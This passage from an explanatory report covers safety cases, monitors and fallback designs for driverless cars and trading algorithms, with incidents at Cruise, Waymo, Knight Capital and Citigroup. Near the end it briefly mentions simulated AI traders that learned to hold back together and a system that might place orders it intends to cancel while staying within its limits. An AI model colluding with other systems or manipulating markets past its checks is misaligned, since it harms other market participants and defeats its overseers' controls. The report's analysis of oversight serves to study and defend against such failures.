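Test miles, crash records and proofs each cover only part of the question, so developers combine them in a structured argument called a safety case. In the safety case Hodge and colleagues describe, developers state what the system is for and where it will operate, base each component's requirements on how that component could contribute to harm, and give evidence that the requirements are met. Testers who did not build the model should check it on held-out data. Somebody must approve the case before deployment, and the developer must keep it up to date for as long as the system runs.

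Part of the case for an imaginary driverless shuttle might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle runs only within its operating domain | Tests of its map limits and weather checks | Fog that forms during a trip |
| It fails to detect fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss | An update to the detector |
| The monitor catches at least 90% of those misses | About 30 misses, all of them caught | A cause that affects the detector and the monitor together |
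| The shuttle stops safely after an alarm | Trials on a test track | Traffic close behind it |

The last column makes this more than a list of test results, because it shows critics where to look and operators which events should reopen the case. Uncertainty also adds up along the chain of claims. If the second and third claims each have 95% confidence, the confidence that both are true may be as low as 90%.

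Waymo says it makes a safety case before it releases a configuration of its system, to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". But a safety case covers only the hazards that its writers list. A case for Uber's test car could have contained excellent evidence about pedestrians on crosswalks and still left out people who cross elsewhere.

### Evidence about the monitor

The safety case relies on the monitor, so developers also need evidence that the monitor works. False alarms are easier to measure than missed failures because ordinary operation provides many chances to observe them. Showing that the monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of normal operation without a false alarm. Developers should do this test before deployment, because people may weaken a monitor that interrupts too often, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking.

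Missed alarms are much harder to measure, because they can occur only when the system fails. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of the detector's failures, a developer needs about 300 failures, all of which the monitor caught. If the detector fails on one pedestrian in 1,000, collecting that many takes about 300,000 encounters with pedestrians. If an improved detector fails on one in 100,000, it takes about 30 million, so evidence for the monitor gets harder to collect as the detector improves. Engineers can collect failures faster by causing them deliberately, for example with a dirty lens or artificial fog, but the result then covers only the causes they thought of.

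The chance of an undetected failure is

chance that the system fails × chance that the monitor misses it, given that the system has failed

A monitor's overall miss rate can understate how often it misses the detector's failures, because the same conditions can affect both. Suppose that the detector fails on one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10% of faults overall. If their failures were independent, one pedestrian in 10,000 would get past both. But if a fifth of the detector's failures happen in fog, and fog also makes the monitor miss 90% of them, the monitor misses 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of the detector's failures, and about one pedestrian in 3,800 gets past both.

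Having separate teams write the system and its monitor does not guarantee that the two will fail independently. Butler and Finelli studied this assumption for aircraft, where engineers run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote of their outputs. They found that neither experiments nor argument could justify assuming independence when the reliability target is so strict. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. If the second program also fails in just 1% of the first program's failures, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. An experiment to distinguish these cases would have to run for tens of millions of hours.

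## What takes over when the system stops

After an alarm, something safer has to take over in time. In the 1990s Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design for this called Simplex, originally so that engineers could try out new control software on a running machine. A capable but unverified controller does the normal work. A simpler controller is kept as a backup; it performs less well, but engineers can analyse it completely. A switch transfers control to the backup while the backup can still bring the machine back to safety.

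The engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine within safe limits. For a cart that balances a pole, a state consists of the pole's angle, the cart's position and how fast each is changing. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha describes a method that uses a function V to assign a number to each state. The engineers choose V so that every state with V below 1 is within the limits and V keeps falling while the simple controller is running. If that controller takes over when V is 0.9, V never reaches 1. The switch recalculates V many times a second and hands control to the simple controller before the capable one can push V past 1.

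This argument relies on the simple controller, the switch, the sensors and the engineers' model of how the machine moves. It requires no proof about the capable controller, which can be a neural network of any size. Sha gives the related example of the Boeing 777, which had a new normal flight controller and a backup that used the control laws of the older 747.

### How early the switch must act

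Suppose that a car's simple controller can only brake in a straight line. If the car travels at speed v, the brakes take effect after a delay t, and they then slow the car at a rate a, it needs

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 30 m/s (67 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 15 metres before the brakes act and 75 metres while they slow it, for a stopping distance of 90 metres. The recovery region is every combination of speed and clear road in which the clear road is at least as long as the stopping distance. If the switch checks ten times a second, it must allow another 3 metres, because the car travels that far between checks.

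Now suppose the sensors reliably detect hazards only within 80 metres. At 30 m/s, the car has already left the recovery region by the time a hazard comes into view, and it would hit a stationary object at about 11 m/s (25 mph) even if the switch acted at once. Setting the stopping distance to 80 metres and solving for v gives a limit of about 28 m/s. The switch must enforce this limit even on an empty road. On a wet road, where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², the limit falls to about 20 m/s.

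### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Engineers now call this family of designs run-time assurance. One version has flown on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot as the capable controller. The system continually predicts the path of a simple escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up hard. It takes control when waiting any longer would bring that path too close to the ground. Because it acts this late, it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

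In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for run-time assurance that describes how to put bounds on an aircraft function too complex to certify by the usual methods. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) built a demonstration around a neural network for taxiing an aircraft. They surrounded the network with several kinds of monitor, and the whole system stayed safe even when the network had defects.

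Taxiing suits the design because a slow aircraft can usually brake to a stop safely. An aircraft about to land can't stop, so its simple controller would have to break off the landing and climb away, which is much harder to verify than braking.

Some systems have no simple safe controller. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can stop where it is and risk being hit from behind, or it can cross to the shoulder. To cross safely, it must detect other vehicles, predict their paths and find a gap, and those abilities may be the ones that have just failed.

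The design also fails when the sensors miss a hazard. The switch compares the stopping distance with the distance to the nearest known obstacle, so a pedestrian the software has not registered will not trigger it. Giving the switch its own sensor reduces this problem, but engineers would then need evidence that the two sensors don't fail under the same conditions.

### People as the fallback

Where no simple controller exists, designers usually hand control to a person. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, yet they may need more of it than before, because they take over only in unusual conditions. They also have to watch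 a system that almost never needs intervention, and experiments had shown that even motivated people can't keep up that kind of attention for much more than half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need the fewest interventions, may require the most spending on operator training.

The standard example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

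Drivers usually have seconds to take over from an automated driving system. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster if a sound or vibration warned them. They were also faster in urgent situations, so part of the spread comes from people taking more time when they have it. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

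These times end when the driver first acts, which may be well before the driver has full control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers who had been looking away needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Such delays lower the maximum speed at which a car can stop within the distance visible ahead. The table gives this speed, calculated from the stopping-distance formula with braking at 6 m/s².

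| Distance at which hazards are visible | Automatic braking (0.5 s delay) | Average driver (2.7 s) | Slow driver (10 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 19 m/s | 11 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 80 m | 28 m/s | 19 m/s | 7 m/s |
| 150 m | 39 m/s | 29 m/s | 13 m/s |

A person is therefore a poor fallback for sudden hazards at high speed, but can be a good one when the car gives warning, for example a minute before it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

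Test operators get no warning if the car doesn't detect a problem, as with the inattentive operator in Tempe. Recent crashes of cars from Avride, a company that offers rides in Dallas through Uber, raise the same concern. On 6 May 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 16 of these crashes, which happened in Dallas and Austin and involved a fleet of an estimated 200 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes videos of the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped ones and hitting stationary objects jutting into the lane. One person reported a minor injury. An operator was in the driver's seat in every case, but only one crash report mentioned the operator trying to intervene, according to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026).

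These reports do not show how often monitors fail, because a successful intervention leaves no crash to report. If Avride's operators had prevented 95% of the crashes their cars were about to cause, there would have been 320 crashes without them instead of 16. A brief report may also leave out an attempt to intervene that came too late, and in some of the crashes another driver turned into the Avride car. The crashes into objects at the edge of the lane are the most worrying, because an attentive driver would normally have had time to brake. According to EVWire's *Avride faces NHTSA probe after 16 robotaxi crashes*, Avride said it had already updated its cars in response to the crashes. A software update does not make the operators more attentive, and if it makes interventions rarer, Bainbridge's argument implies that their attention will get worse.

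### When pulling over did the harm

A driverless car has no one in the driver's seat to take over, so it usually falls back to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state described earlier. Reaching that state can be dangerous. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

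| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event | The Cruise car's response |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman | Continues at about 18 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | Speeds up slightly |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Wrongly detects a side impact |
| 1.78 s | She is under the car | Comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | She is still under the car | Starts to pull over |
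| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect | Continues to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Her legs make a wheel slip | Begins to slow |
| 8.8 s | Part of her body is still under the car | Stops for good |

Braking at −0.78 seconds would have avoided her. The car then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and might have gone on for as much as 100 feet if the slipping wheel had not triggered a stop. The software detected a problem with the car's motion but did not detect that a person was trapped.

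Just before the impact, the software could no longer reliably identify the woman, but it detected something in the way and braked on the sound assumption that this might be a person. That was safer than the rule in Uber's software, which assumed that an unidentified object would stay still. But the assumption no longer controlled the car once it had stopped. The car moved off again after about a twentieth of a second, even though it had just hit something it had presumed to be a person and then lost track of.

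Two errors led the car to move. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the software pulled over because it had classified the collision as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains that the software also had the wrong position for the car and did not detect that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the ordinary sense. In Simplex terms, the fallback started from a false description of the car's state, so it could make things worse even while working as designed.

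Normal driving had provided almost no evidence about this part of the system. According to the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state, the crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles. Developers can test a pullover after an ordinary fault thousands of times without learning whether it is safe with someone under the wheels, so they have to think of that case and stage it with a dummy.

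Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move at all until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. He suspects that criticism of Cruise's earlier cars for blocking traffic encouraged designers to clear the lane quickly. But waiting would have delayed traffic very little. If a fleet has ten collisions of any kind per million miles and each car waits 30 seconds, the total delay is five minutes per million miles. A car that is on fire or stopped on a railway line would need an exception.

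The rule also depends on a remote assistant being able to answer within seconds. Cruise's staff connected that fast, but only one car needed them at the time.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at some signals a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

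Waymo (2026) told the state's public utilities regulator that some signals had failed by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Waymo didn't explain the timing in its filing, though the sun set at about then. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, the mayor had texted its chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit, 2026).

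Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, which seems to confuse stops with vehicles. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Crews had to retrieve the car in the rest, a little over 60.

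A temporary stop can still do harm if it comes at the wrong moment. According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

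### Why the backlog grew

A simple queue explains how cars that could handle most dark signals still blocked the streets. Waymo has not published its request rates, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 60. Then

requests waiting = (60 − 40) × minutes since the surge began

After four minutes, 80 requests are waiting and a new one waits two minutes, long enough to count as one of the stops in Waymo's filing. After ten minutes, 200 are waiting and the delay is five minutes. If the cars then send only 30 requests a minute, the backlog shrinks by ten a minute and takes 20 minutes to clear.

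The queue gives little warning before it overflows. If requests arrive at random and the assistants together work like one fast server, the average time from request to answer, in minutes, is

1 / (capacity − demand)

With a capacity of 40 requests a minute, the response time is 3 seconds when the cars send 20 requests a minute and 6 seconds when they send 30. It rises to 30 seconds at 38 requests a minute and to a full minute at 39. A company that watched only its response times would have found them excellent until shortly before the service broke down.

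A real backlog can't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests for help and the fleet is finite. But waiting cars cause congestion, which leads other cars to send requests. Photographs from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars in a particular order. This is difficult for a system that treats each car's problem separately.

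Each car's request was reasonable on its own, like the trading pauses that drained liquidity from the market in 2010. But under the earlier rule for abstention, the confidence below which a car should ask for help depends on the harm from handing over, which rises with the number of other cars asking. If an error does 100 units of harm and a backlog raises the harm from handing over from 2 units to 10, the threshold should drop from 98% to 90%, and the cars should settle more of these cases themselves. A car can't make this adjustment without knowing the length of the queue.

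The blackout may also have disrupted remote assistance directly, since it needs a connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo doesn't mention the network outage as a cause, but it says power cuts at its own facilities led it to start recalling cars at about 3 p.m.

### What Waymo changed

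Waymo started by reducing the demand for assistance. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there the reason for the dark signals and reduces the number of confirmations they request. In the illustrative queue, cutting requests by a little over a third would prevent any backlog without extra staff. However, the cars now make more decisions without a human check, and Waymo has published no figures on how often those checks used to prevent a mistake.

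Waymo also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which could shorten the 55 minutes that passed between the surge and the suspension. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents and trained the people who answer the emergency hotline, but they would not say how many staff they had added. The company then had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to KQED. It also would not commit to connecting its software to the fire department's "avoid the area" notices. Since July 2026, state law has required robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

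Marking blackout regions solves the problem of blackouts, but an earthquake could stop the cars for many reasons at once, including debris, damaged roads and crowds. If 800 cars sent requests for help in the same minute, assistants who could handle 40 requests a minute would need 20 minutes to answer them all, even if every question were as easy as whether a traffic light was out. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup capacity for such events, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Koopman told the same outlet that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Backup staff would be idle most of the time, and Bainbridge's argument implies that they would need regular drills to be useful.

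A stopped car still uses power for its computers and sensors, so stopping in traffic is a stable state only while the battery lasts. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, as Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had reduced its fleet ahead of the forecast storm, and it suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m. At least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Remote operators took half an hour to move one of them, with a passenger inside, to the right-hand lane. Far fewer cars got stuck than in the blackout. Withdrawing part of the fleet early probably helped,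 although a flood also closes fewer junctions than a power cut. These cars stopped, unlike the Waymo car that had kept going in San Antonio that spring, but some were already in the water. Turning back before reaching the water would have been safer, but a car can do that only if it recognises the flood while it still has room to turn.

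## Stopping trading algorithms

A trading firm should be able to stop a program within seconds, because it only has to cancel the waiting orders and send no more. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In that time the router made over 4 million trades, most of them unintended, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US securities regulator's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes what went wrong.

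### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the router's servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which no longer had anything to make it stop.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. The router made about 19,000 trades for each of the 212 customer orders affected.

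The first warnings were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to Knight's staff from 8:01 a.m., naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then noticed a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool did not display this limit and nothing connected it to the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, so at the average pace it would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

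Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Because incoming orders still carried the flag, Power Peg then ran on those servers too.

A working stop therefore needs a limit set in advance and connected to the orders, and an alarm that reaches someone who will recognise it as an alarm. That person needs the authority to stop trading and a way to do it before the fault is diagnosed, such as cutting the router's connection to the exchanges. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router handled about 1% of all US trading in listed shares, so an engineer who disconnected it by mistake would have had to justify a major interruption. Investigating for another ten minutes may have seemed safer, but Knight lost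 an average of about $100 million every ten minutes.

Knight already had an automatic stop in one trading group, which shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

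A stop cannot undo trades. After Knight stopped the router, it still had to close its positions, and its loss came to about 7% of their value. A rough formula for the damage is

loss ≈ (position limit + pace of trading × delay) × share lost in closing the positions

Suppose the position limit is $50 million, an algorithm builds positions at Knight's average pace of $2.5 million a second, and closing them loses 7% of their value. An automatic block that acts at once keeps the loss to $3.5 million. If a person needs a minute to react, the positions reach $200 million and the loss is $14 million.

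### Rules for firms

The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure, the SEC's market access rule (15c3-5), adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have clearly wrong prices or sizes, or duplicate earlier orders. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. The staff did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

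The European Union's standard is more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) includes these duties:

| Control | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Use a test environment separate from live trading, and check that the algorithm works in stressed markets and that staff can switch it off where necessary |
| Pre-trade controls | Block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and cap the number of messages sent |
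| Execution throttle | Disable a system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on |
| Real-time alerts | Generate an alert within five seconds of the event |
| Kill functionality | Be able to cancel immediately any or all unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues |
| Orderly shutdown | Be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading |

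An execution throttle would have suited Knight's fault because it counts repetitions, whatever their cause. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order. Otherwise, staff could stop a faulty algorithm only by cancelling every order, which they would hesitate to do.

Firms must test once a year that their systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. After a quiet half-year, twice the peak may still be far below the volumes in a crisis. Shutting an algorithm down in an orderly way can conflict with cancelling all its orders immediately. If an algorithm has bought shares and is about to sell a matching futures contract, cancelling the sale leaves the firm exposed to a fall in price. The regulation requires firms to plan how they will manage such leftover positions, which is the trading equivalent of planning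 a minimal risk condition.

### Warnings that a trader could override

Citigroup's London trading company had many of these controls on 2 May 2022, when it sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the order minute by minute.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for units of an index. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. A price feed was down, and the system used −1 as the price of a unit. The mistake was hidden because the figure the trader checked was −58,000,000, as the trader expected.

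The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 lines visible. Of these warnings, 65 came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest came from soft blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the PRA, the Bank of England's regulator of large financial firms. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down, and clicked "OK" in another window that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion. A soft block relies on the judgment of the person who made the mistake, who still believes the order is right.

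Hard blocks had stopped $248 billion of the basket by then. Later controls rejected or suspended most of the rest, but the algorithm kept selling what was left. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 a.m. and cancelled the order at 9:10, 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

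The staff responsible for monitoring trading did not stop it. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were calling other desks and checking the news to learn why the market had fallen. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

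Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The London desk had no such block when the incident occurred, and a similar one would have cancelled the whole order. London added one 11 days later, with a limit of $4 billion. Other controls still have to catch smaller errors, because a basket ten times the intended size would have been worth only $580 million.

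Another control suspended sales of a share when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. The two regulators fined the firm almost £62 million in total.

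After this crash, European regulators examined how firms set their pre-trade controls. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, states that a block is hard only if no trader or trading desk can override it. It recommends that traders have to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order. ESMA also expects firms to apply limits to the cumulative total of the small orders as well as to each one, which would address the fault at Knight.

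### Circuit breakers and price bands

When a firm's own controls fail, an exchange can still stop trading for everyone. In the United States, a fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close triggers the market-wide circuit breakers. If the index closed at 6,000, they work as follows:

| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
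| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. Single shares have a separate system of price bands, called limit up-limit down.

1. The system averages a share's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price, and updates it when the average has moved by at least 1%.
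2. It sets a band around that price, generally 5% either way for large companies' shares and 10% for most others. The bands are wider for very cheap shares and, in many cases, near the close.
3. Exchanges do not allow trades outside the band. If the reference price is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can sell below $95.
4. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $95 and those shares remain unsold for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The same happens in reverse at $105.
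5. The share's main exchange reopens trading with an auction, which collects orders and matches as many as possible at a single price.

Price bands catch sudden moves but miss slow ones because the reference price follows the market. If a share falls steadily, its average price over the past five minutes is roughly its price two and a half minutes ago. A share falling 1% a minute is about 2.5% below that average, well inside a 5% band. It must fall close to 2% a minute to trigger a pause. The market-wide breaker compares the index with a fixed price, so it can also catch a slow decline.

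### When a thousand pauses made prices worse

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the price bands caused more than 1,200 pauses in fewer than 500 US shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. The S&P 500 fell by a little over 5%, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

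Professional traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many of the underlying shares had paused or not yet opened. Traders could not tell what the funds were worth or offset their risk, and many withdrew. One large S&P 500 fund fell about a quarter below its previous close, while another fell about 8%. Some pauses also delayed the recovery, because a price jumping back to a sensible level can hit the upper band and trigger a pause.

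Each pause gave traders in one share time to think, but it also removed a price that traders elsewhere needed. Trading firms' own safety pauses had interacted in a similarly harmful way in the 2010 crash. Exchanges later changed the reopening auctions so that a share stays paused while its buy and sell orders are far out of balance, and the range of prices at which it can reopen gradually widens.

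### Whether halts help

Trading halts are most justified when prices fall because buyers are temporarily missing, as they were in the crash of 2010. If prices are falling because of bad news, a halt cannot restore them, and it prevents people who need cash from selling.

The market-wide breaker stopped US trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, each time after a 7% fall. On three of those days the index closed even lower, with losses of 7.6%, 9.5% and 12%, but it never reached the 13% fall that would have triggered a second halt. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended. However, its members had helped to run the system, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it.

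Critics also argue that a halt can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. If traders expect a halt at 7%, they may rush to sell at 6%. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) uses a mathematical model to show how traders who fear being locked out can trade earlier and make prices more volatile. China's experience in January 2016 seemed to confirm this. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time less than half an hour after opening, and regulators then suspended the breaker.

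Evidence from individual shares is mixed on whether prices accelerate as they approach a limit. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices on the Taiwan exchange accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. Such studies have to separate a rush to trade from ordinary momentum, since a share close to its limit is already moving fast.

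The difference may be because Spanish traders faced a wait of minutes, while those in Taiwan might not be able to trade at the price they wanted until the next day. This favours short halts, with a wide gap between the price fall that triggers one halt and the fall that triggers the next. China left only two percentage points between a pause and closing for the day, whereas the United States leaves 13.

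### Trading systems that nobody can fully explain

Price and volume limits also work on a learned system because they do not depend on how a program reaches its decisions. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the wholesale markets standards body FMSB, describes the use of more advanced AI in financial markets as "relatively nascent" but growing. ESMA reports that some firms use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often with no human involved. A firm can put hard limits in the conventional algorithm without understanding the model that produces the signals, much as the Simplex design guards against errors by an unverified controller.

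ESMA does not treat such limits as sufficient. In its briefing, it asks firms to consider the risks of AI-generated signals when they set limits, and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It bases this on an existing rule that compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of the algorithms. A firm may be able to meet this standard for a neural network by describing the network's inputs, aim and usual behaviour, even though nobody can explain why it placed a particular order. The briefing does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, and ESMA (2026) describes it as non-binding. The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because it does not currently class AI trading as high-risk.

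Limits work well for containing a malfunction like Knight's, but they do not detect harmful trading by a system that stays within them. The simulated traders that learned to hold back together placed less aggressive orders, which no maximum order size would block. A system might also learn to place orders of ordinary size and price that it intends to cancel. The EU standard requires separate surveillance for market manipulation, but the alerts may not come until the next trading day. Limits also do not prevent many firms from selling at once, since each firm can stay within its own.

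A firm that knows why its system trades can more easily judge whether the behaviour is manipulative. But its explanation can be wrong or out of date, so the firm also needs to test what the system does when other traders respond. Many firms may not be ready to run such tests. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of firms that trade with their own money. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, the regulator found that simulation tests often lacked sophistication and focused more on whether algorithms operated properly than on misconduct.

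ESMA says a firm should consider testing again after changes such as retraining, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. If each daily update raises a system's average order size by 1%, no single update looks important, but the average doubles in 70 days. A firm should therefore compare each new version with both yesterday's version and the last one it fully tested.

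ESMA also expects firms to set limits with the full range of possible trading signals in mind. Nobody can list that range for a system they cannot explain, so it is cautious to assume the system will do the most harmful thing its limits allow. If it can hold up to $5 million in each of 200 stocks, it could buy the maximum in all of them at once and hold $1 billion. A firm that could not survive the loss this might cause needs to cap the total below $1 billion, however well the system has traded so far.

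## Who decides to withdraw a system and when it may return

A limit on orders or speed contains a system while it runs. If a fault keeps recurring, somebody has to decide whether to withdraw the system, fully or partly, and later whether it may return. Waymo and its regulators faced both decisions repeatedly in 2026 over the company's freeway service.

### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Its problems on freeways began in construction zones.

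The spring events in the table come from Waymo's own account to the federal road safety regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn events come from press reports of a second filing, mainly Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
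|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix of cars driving past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo's field safety committee meets from 20 April and restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
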